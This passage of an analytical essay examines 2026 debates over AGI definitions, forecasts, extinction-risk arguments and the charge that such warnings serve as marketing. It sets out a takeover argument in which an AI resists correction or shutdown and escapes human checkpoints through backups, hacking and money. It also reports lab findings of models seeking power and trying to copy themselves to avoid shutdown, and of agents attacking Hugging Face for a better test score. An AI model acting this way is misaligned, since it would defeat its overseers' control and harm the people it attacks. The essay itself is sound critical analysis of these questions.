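| *Levels of AGI* | Match unskilled people (emerging) or the median skilled adult (competent) across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, at the emerging level; competent is debatable |
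| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Unclear; the older GPT-5 scored 57 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | No |
| Reported Microsoft contract | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Depends on OpenAI's future profits |

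The charter makes no exception for physical work, such as mending a roof, which Astra can't do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that tests whole office workflows. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on tasks from 44 occupations. These scores don't compare Astra directly with people, so they don't completely rule out that it meets the charter's standard, but they make it seem unlikely that Astra beats professionals in *every* occupation.

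Unlike the others, the contract measures commercial success more than a machine's ability. A mediocre program with a monopoly could pass, even though a brilliant program given away for free would fail.

The critics are right about public announcements of AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, declared AGI twice in 2026. In March he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked about an AI that could start a technology business and build it into one worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). In September he gave no definition. He posted that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). TechSpot (2026) remarked that he sounded both times as if he was just trying to sell more chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus accused him of "a takeover of a scientific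 question by corporate fiat", quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

Sceptics can be inconsistent about definitions too. The consultancy Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived, makes this complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-authored the ten-part definition with Hendrycks and colleagues, but he judged Astra by ten different tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus says he would be surprised if the model managed even five. The tasks may well be too hard for a test of AGI, but he committed to them in 2024, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra.

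### Forecasts that leave the word out

Forecasters can work around the vagueness of "artificial general intelligence" by asking about particular tasks, because checking those forecasts doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel often does this. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the example of a question about when self-driving cars will account for 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

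These forecasts can also be proved wrong quickly, which is a virtue. In April 2026 the institute asked the panel about METR's time horizons, this time at 80 percent success. The longest horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already most of the increase that experts had expected by December.

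Forecasts about specific tasks can be tested, which answers the strict claim that nobody can test predictions about advanced AI. Critics can reply that the people who make the grandest promises rarely write down testable forecasts, and that a forecast as modest as AI driving a fifth of taxi rides would not raise $40 billion. Someone must also decide which tasks would add up to AGI, and that brings back the disagreement over how to define it.

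### How far away

Forecasters surveyed in 2026 gave very different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, by the demanding definition in the table. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

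If AGI has only an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, an even chance overall requires a 62.5 percent chance conditional on its arriving this century, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' estimates reach that level between 2050 and 2065. By the same arithmetic, they gave AGI roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but a one-in-five chance within thirteen years is hard to call "not near" without qualification.

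Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates had moved two years later within a year, though in 2020 the median forecast was still 50 years away. By late July 2026, the date on Metaculus's own list of questions was slightly earlier, at October 2032. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, criticises the site's definition of AGI as too strict because it requires general robotic skills, and too lax because it does not require the ability to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

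The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in that year. The scenario is not a median forecast, although people often treat it as one. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace. Other things being equal, AGI would therefore arrive sooner. However, the trend is getting harder to check, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

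The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also raised its expectations, this time about how much AI will change society by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their rating slightly, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slowest of the panel's scenarios for 2030 described something close to AGI. If so, the answers about those scenarios may exaggerate how much progress experts expect. The objection doesn't affect the median of 2050, which comes from a separate question with its own definition.

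The AI Now Institute relies on a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers as evidence that AGI isn't near. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84 percent considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for it. This is good evidence against the idea that companies only need bigger computers. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher who thinks one more big idea is necessary could give both answers and still expect that idea within five years.

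The forecasts support the critics against the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts in 2025 fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The institute suspects from recent benchmark results that the experts may be too cautious, but correcting for that would not necessarily mean that AGI will arrive next year.

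### What the disappointments of 2025 meant

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman had said felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that technical bugs and OpenAI's quickly reversed decision to shut off its older models overshadowed whatever progress GPT-5 had made. Many people found GPT-5 worse in everyday use. Talk of a financial bubble grew, and MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a package of articles, aimed to make expectations more realistic.

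Some of the loudest sceptics were in the White House. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Critics such as Bender and Hanna want more regulation of AI companies, whereas people in Sacks's camp worried that regulation would stifle those companies.

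Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and they interpreted the same events differently. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they saw GPT-5 as a distraction and the bubble as a temporary setback. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that the field had gone from expecting AGI in many decades to expecting it within a few years to 20 years. She thought the problem would be urgent even if AGI were 30 years away.

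The sceptics compared GPT-5 with Altman's advertising, which it failed to match, while those who expected AGI compared it with the longer trend. GPT-5 scored more than twice GPT-4's 27 percent on the measure developed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Krishnan's "proven" was premature, since one disappointing launch can't show that AGI isn't imminent. Scores on new tests such as ARC-AGI-3 also rose very quickly in 2026.

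Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter, told Obsolete that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a delay refutes the whole case. But people who say the date doesn't matter can't also use an early date to make their warnings more urgent.

### Does a bubble explain it?

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, turned the mood of that year into an argument against warnings of extinction. Those warnings usually rely on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, reasons as follows:

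1. Nobody has observed a system that keeps improving itself in this way.
2. Companies are paying more and more for smaller and smaller gains.
3. Investors are pouring trillions into chips that quickly lose their value, which the economist David McWilliams calls "digital lettuce", while revenues lag.
4. The fear of superintelligence is therefore a speculative idea that a speculative bubble has inflated.

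Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Many British investors lost their money in the railway bubble of the 1840s, even though the trains worked. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had expected too much profit too soon, but it would be little evidence of what the machines could eventually do.

The evidence for slowing progress was weak from the start. El Louadi reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

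He also presents a chart of progress since 2012 that shows no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power, not from test results, using a formula that turns steady growth in computing into steady improvement. A burst of self-improvement could therefore hardly have shown up in the line.

The claim about revenue has partly held up. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). Revenue on that scale is hard to call imaginary. But El Louadi puts the company's annual losses at $13.5 billion, and the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment. Revenue is growing quickly from a small base, but it is still unclear whether it will catch up with spending in time.

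El Louadi also holds his opponents to a stricter standard than himself. He lists "300M+ jobs at risk" among the observable harms, but that figure is a forecast, much like AGI. To his credit, he says that his data end in 2025 and don't rule out a later acceleration.

### AI's part in AI research

The claim that nobody has observed self-improvement is the one most likely to go out of date. El Louadi wrote that humans had conceived, specified and implemented every major advance of 2023 to 2025. He argues that even when a program searches for better programs, people decide where it may look and what counts as better. The weakest part of his claim is that humans did all the implementing, because much of that work is programming, and the best models can now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

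In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. The announcement is not evidence that OpenAI can build one, and even a successful intern would work on problems that somebody else had chosen. AI may turn out to be much better at running experiments than at judging what the results are worth, and a machine would need to do both to design its own successor.

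If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, it should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on that index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. El Louadi said this kind of break was missing, but the index can't show what caused it. Since then the index has risen steadily by 14 or 15 points a year, including in 2026, which is fast progress but not the runaway process that Good described. Any help from AI may take time to show up in finished models, or it may only be making up for problems that are getting harder.

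## The claim that extinction warnings lack evidence

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

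Critics say that nobody has given good grounds for statements like these, however sincere the people who make them.

### Insiders and doubters

Coxon's message was hardly new, but it reached far more people than earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

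Better-known researchers then backed the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to an essay in *Prospect*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that people could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon and that most people could die. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

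Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, asked in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* why the discussion was "not anchored to the evidence". She recalled that Sam Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now seems quaint. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told BBC radio that she was "shocked", but that some of the messaging could be marketing.

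Hooker's example is a fair reason to be wary of alarms from AI companies, but it is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because a warning that was wrong about a weak model could still be right about a powerful one.

The insiders deserve some weight too, since they see models and measurements that outsiders don't, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with a mission of avoiding catastrophe and attracted employees who shared it, so it is no surprise that their staff worry about extinction. Training language models also doesn't make anyone an expert on epidemics or nuclear command. In the Prospect essay, Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with industry insiders believed and critics confined to a "sceptics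 box".

Both sides agree that current models pose no risk of extinction. Coxon told CNN that there is currently "no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger said much the same. Their warning is about future systems, which nobody can examine yet, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

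### The argument and its weak points

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning before they turn to its critics. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and is also affiliated with the university KU Leuven. His employer has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the paper spells out its premises, so readers can check them for themselves. In outline, the argument runs:

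1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably adopt instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching almost any other goal. Examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources.
3. An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is not doing what they intended and try to correct it or shut it down, it will resist, because they would be stopping it from reaching its goal.
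5. It will be so much better than people at planning and persuasion that they can't regain control.

This gets only as far as losing control. To reach extinction, one has to add a sixth step:

6. An AI beyond human control would have both a reason and the means to kill everyone.

Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots") doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong. She has a point, since a machine able to outwit humanity could surely work out that people don't want to die, but it might understand what people want and still not act on it. In a mild example of this, chatbots detected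 a novelist's wish for recognition but often gave her feedback she hadn't requested.

Software can pursue an aim without wanting anything, as chess programs do. This weakens the usual objection to instrumental goals, which is that a language model has no goals. A better objection is that developers train a language model on a huge variety of text and tasks, whereas a chess program has one fixed aim. The language model may not pursue any single aim persistently enough for staying switched on to matter.

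The philosopher David Thorstad argues against a rapid gain in AI's intelligence on the grounds that research is becoming less productive, hardware is improving more slowly, and any way of improving AI will eventually run into resource limits and the laws of physics. He says the idea that machines could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. His argument is persuasive against unlimited growth, but less so against growth that stops somewhere above us, because the laws of physics don't obviously set the limit at human level.

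Some people who warn of danger don't rely on the comparison with mice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that to become very dangerous, AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities, not all of them. This claim is easier to believe, but it weakens the rest of the argument, because the less a system's abilities exceed ours, the harder it is to show that people could never regain control of it.

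The critics' case is strongest against the final step. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the temperature, sequence and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he adds that drug design would otherwise be very easy. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but warned that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions.

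Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making the virus, since people already ask chatbots which experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it could use an automated laboratory instead. Each reply removes one obstacle by assuming more ability, but neither shows that someone could make a pathogen that kills *everyone*. An AI could also take control and leave people alive. Hindustan Times mentions speculation that machines might keep people as pets, or that people might gradually hand over control until they can no longer direct their own future. These outcomes would be existential catastrophes, but not extinction.

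Coxon admits that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". People who share his view often say this is to be expected, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. The comparison has some merit, but the beginner knows that the grandmaster exists and has seen her win. Chess also gives both players equal forces, whereas a computer program starts without hands, laboratories or an army.

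### What models have done so far

The argument was once purely theoretical, but some evidence now supports parts of it. According to Hindustan Times, laboratory research has shown that models can learn to seek power and may take steps to avoid a shutdown, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. CBS News reports that within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools.

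These findings make it harder to dismiss instrumental goals as an invention of philosophers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to a better test score, though this is not evidence that they were trying to preserve themselves. Laboratory results also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. If a model avoids shutdown when researchers have given it a strong goal and an easy way out, that shows such behaviour is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour would be in ordinary use.

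None of this is evidence for the later steps. The agents didn't make themselves more intelligent, and OpenAI could still stop them. A break-in also falls far short of killing 8.3 billion people. Coxon calls such events "warning shots", which is reasonable if he means they show where safeguards are weak.

There is better evidence of danger from people who misuse AI, which Swoboda and colleagues treat as a separate route to extinction. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such work can also lead to better vaccines, so the request doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. This route doesn't require a superintelligence or a machine with its own goals. But it would still require a pathogen that leaves no survivors, and few people seeking a weapon would choose one that would kill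 them too.

In August, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from its models as low. But it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw early signs that AI research might be accelerating, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Hubinger said his main worry was superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement." Public evidence for recursive self-improvement is still thin, since AI's measured progress has been fast but fairly steady.

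### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for articles on AI and existential risk. They found 188 after removing duplicates and narrowed these to 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one, looking for undefended assumptions.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat humans and machines as rivals and use benchmarks to track the contest. A considerable proportion describe dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or sentience, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. One author expects that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the predicted futures are mostly "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems that it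 would be nice to have instead of the actual ones.

The papers' omission of chips and money is a serious gap. An AI that needs enormous data centres can't hide on a laptop, and whoever controls the electricity has some control over the AI. Anyone who predicts a sudden takeover should explain how the AI would get around these limits. The reviewers also complain that none of the papers started from inflation, right-wing populism or the rise of Africa, but it is not obvious how these are relevant to whether an AI would resist being switched off.

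Their point about consciousness is right about the papers that rely on machines being conscious, but it doesn't apply to the argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out, because no step in that argument requires a machine to feel anything. Some of the reviewed papers also define dangerous AI by what it can do, such as planning, persuading and hacking.

The review has limits as an assessment of the whole subject. Its literature search was done on 27 September 2024, so it could not include research on the models of 2025 and 2026. It acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but excludes them to focus on peer-reviewed work. It mostly uses phrases such as "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts. Even if all 81 papers argued badly, their conclusion could still be true. The review is good evidence that much of the published case for extinction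 risk is weaker than its confident tone suggests, which is roughly what the critics had been saying.

### What "10 percent" can mean

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of millions of houses. No such record exists, or could exist, for human extinction by AI. A figure like Hubinger's can only express his own degree of belief, because it isn't a frequency and there is no accepted model for calculating it. He acknowledged this when he wrote "I personally think".

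People's figures also refer to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, but these are hard to compare without knowing what each person was predicting.

| Speaker | How likely | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10 percent | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
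| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | No date reported |
| Samuel Marks | "Could" happen | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | The next few years |
| Nate Soares | "Most likely outcome" | Everyone on the planet dies | No date reported |

Amodei's 25 percent is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's 10 percent, because Amodei's figure includes outcomes that are very bad but don't kill everyone. A headline that set the two figures side by side would mislead readers even if it quoted both correctly.

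Surveys of researchers can be misleading in the same way. Bareis and colleagues note that several of the papers cite a survey by Grace and colleagues in which experts, on average, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. That forecast is about when such machines will exist, not whether they would kill anyone. A useful survey of extinction risk would have to define the outcome and the period, and identify its respondents. None of the figures in the table comes from a survey.

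Many critics think such numbers do more harm than good. Bareis and colleagues argue that they give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity" and establish the people who publish them as experts. They cite one paper that puts the risk at about 0.05 percent if developers build AI agents of a certain kind, and another that argues humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100 at the latest. When published estimates differ this much, a precise figure overstates what anyone knows.

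Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the related complaint that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. The same Scripps News article compares the warnings with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which one can at least check by seeing whether he has a vehicle or a lander, and he has neither. Khlaaf is right that the headline figure can't be falsified, because if humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger can say that he always thought survival more likely. But researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether models resist correction more often as they become more capable.

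The arithmetic of a long argument explains much of the disagreement. Suppose someone accepts the six steps above and gives each a certain probability, assuming that the earlier ones have already come true. The chance of extinction by this route is all six multiplied together:

- With 50 percent at each step, it is a little under 2 percent.
- With 70 percent at each step, it is about 12 percent.
- With 90 percent at each step, it is about 53 percent.

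People who disagree moderately about each step will therefore disagree much more about the result. The calculation is crude, since it leaves out human misuse and splitting the argument into more steps lowers the total. But it does show that, to reach 10 percent by this route, Hubinger would need an average of about 68 percent for each step, including the one in which the AI kills everybody. If he stated his six numbers, his critics would have something specific to dispute.

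There is also a good case for using numbers. The standard way to compare risks is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. For 8.3 billion people, a 10 percent chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths, while a 0.1 percent chance means 8.3 million. A government might reasonably spend much more to prevent the first than the second. If it refuses to estimate the risk, it still has to decide how much to spend, and it will be acting as if the risk were small or large without saying so.

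Giving a probability can also be more honest than describing a risk in words. Coxon's "could kill us all" is compatible with a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, while Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is specific enough to dispute.

The calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it. Changing that probability from 10 percent to 0.1 percent removes more than 800 million expected deaths, and no measurement shows which figure is closer to the truth. People who make many short-term forecasts can show that events they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten, but a good record on elections or benchmark scores may not carry over to something that has never happened. A stated probability of extinction is therefore most useful as a summary of someone's reasons, and without them it mainly shows how worried that person is.

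### Is the problem really people?

Some sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but think that research on superintelligence is the wrong response. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, the real dangers come from people who are careless, selfish or too ready to believe the hype. They reconstruct it from comments in the press and don't claim that any particular critic holds every premise:

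1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing that frailty.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk by doing something worthwhile anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AGI or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues mainly reject the last premise. Someone who wants to prevent careless decisions about powerful AI has to know which decisions would be dangerous, and may need to study takeover scenarios to find out. People can also work on both.

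They also question whether frailty is always involved. Separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly, yet their work could be dangerous when combined. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination is a frailty. But by that standard, every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and the first premise is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

Finally, they doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough, especially if humanity gets only one chance with a superintelligence. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This disagreement is a reason for caution, but it also weakens the warnings, because Hinton's group could be the one that is wrong.

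The objections refute the conclusion that nobody needs to study superintelligence, but they leave the practical advice mostly intact. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human failings. Coxon's complaint is largely about such failings. He says Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

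### Could people stop it in time?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest answer to the fear of a doomsday computer: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, although by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

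1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, its dependence on people for electricity and chips, the creation of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons, and the chance to switch it off.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

People could therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions. Blake Richards and colleagues developed this idea in the magazine *Noema*. They argue that a superintelligence would even try to preserve us, because it would need us as we need plants for oxygen.

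Swoboda and colleagues think any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists comes too late, because such a system could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons, keep backups of itself in many places, and prepare for attempts to switch it off. They use Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Using it is fair when replying to people who grant that such a machine might exist, but it makes the conclusion almost true by definition. A real system might be brilliant at hacking but poor at running a chip factory, and then its dependence on people would matter a great deal.

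They are more hopeful about not building a dangerous system at all, which requires people to recognise one in advance and agree not to make it. Both are difficult. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, and developers still understand little of what happens inside them. Even a visible warning may not be enough, as in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. As for agreement, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

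That evidence looked less conclusive by September 2026. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to NDTV, Amodei then called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk backed him. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, and Coxon doesn't think the industry is on track to stop a global race.

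Hooker calls a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement", because people already have capable models and a few large companies would set the pace for everyone else. She is right that a pause wouldn't remove those models. But Coxon fears models that nobody has built yet, and the companies can still decide not to build them.

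## The claim that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had good reason to expect the accusation, because critics had been making it against AI developers since at least 2019 and both of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning to sell shares to the public. Within about a month, two writers had answered him in essays with "sales pitch" in the title.

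### What criti-hype means

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Critics do this when they accept the makers' claims about how powerful a technology is but predict disaster instead of great benefits.

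Suppose a company claims that its software can read job applicants' emotions from their faces. An opponent who warns that employers will soon know everyone's innermost feelings is repeating the company's sales claim, while one who points out that the software mostly guesses is disputing it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, gives a real example. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion-reading software as a tool of mass manipulation, which assumes that it works extremely well. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to concentrate on the harm it was actually doing.

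Some writers now apply Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to the makers of the technology. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated *self*-criticism that promotes the power of technology. This accusation differs from one against outside critics because a company's executives may profit from exaggerating, while an outside critic who exaggerates gives the company free publicity and usually gets nothing for it.

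### From fear to sales

The argument that warnings are advertising runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who warns that a product could end humanity implies that it is enormously powerful.
2. A company that seems to own something so powerful attracts money, customers and favourable rules.
3. AI companies therefore benefit from warnings about their own products.
4. People should therefore discount the warnings.

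Brian Merchant's *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) makes a detailed case for the second step. He thinks fear makes ordinary people curious enough to try a "scary" chatbot and, more importantly, makes managers worry that their competitors will buy the technology first. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that this worry drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines were useful.

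Some warnings work much better as advertising than others. One of Merchant's examples is a paper in which OpenAI and university researchers estimated how many jobs language models could affect. A manager who hears that software will soon do half of her department's work has an obvious reason to buy it. Hearing that it might kill her by 2036 gives her no particular reason to buy it this year, or from this supplier. Warnings of extinction seem more likely to impress investors, who are paying for a company's distant future, although they would benefit only if they survived.

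*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways in which talk of existential risk can help executives win favourable rules, even if no customer buys anything out of fear. Executives can dominate the discussion of regulation and present themselves to lawmakers as the only people who can deal with the danger. They can also appear to support regulation while steering it away from ordinary products, which pose no existential risk.

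The argument has a strong version, in which companies issue warnings in order to benefit, and a weak one, in which they benefit whether or not they intend to. Merchant holds the strong version. He argues that if a chief executive keeps telling the public how worried he is about his own product, it must serve his marketing strategy. The weak version requires no such motive, and according to *Views on AI aren't binary*, even well-meaning academics can accidentally promote corporate interests when they talk about extinction.

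Proving the strong version would require internal memos that reveal the motive, or behaviour that makes no sense without it. The weak version requires evidence that warnings bring in money or influence. These writers assume that effect but do not measure it. A researcher could test it by describing the same company to two groups of investors, including a warning from its chief executive for only one group, and comparing what each group would pay for shares.

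### The model OpenAI held back

The accusation is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not release the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI instead released a version 8 percent of the size. It was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so GPT-2 is a poor example of a false alarm about extinction.

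Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, said secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources, while malicious people could rebuild the model from the published ideas. The digital rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. People in AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

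The announcement contains evidence for both sides. It brought OpenAI a great deal of attention and ended with a note that the organisation was hiring. Later that year OpenAI changed from a non-profit into a company with capped profits, which meant it would want investors. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. Its staff also made admissions that advertisers rarely volunteer: they were unsure about the decision, they had chosen the sample texts by hand, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

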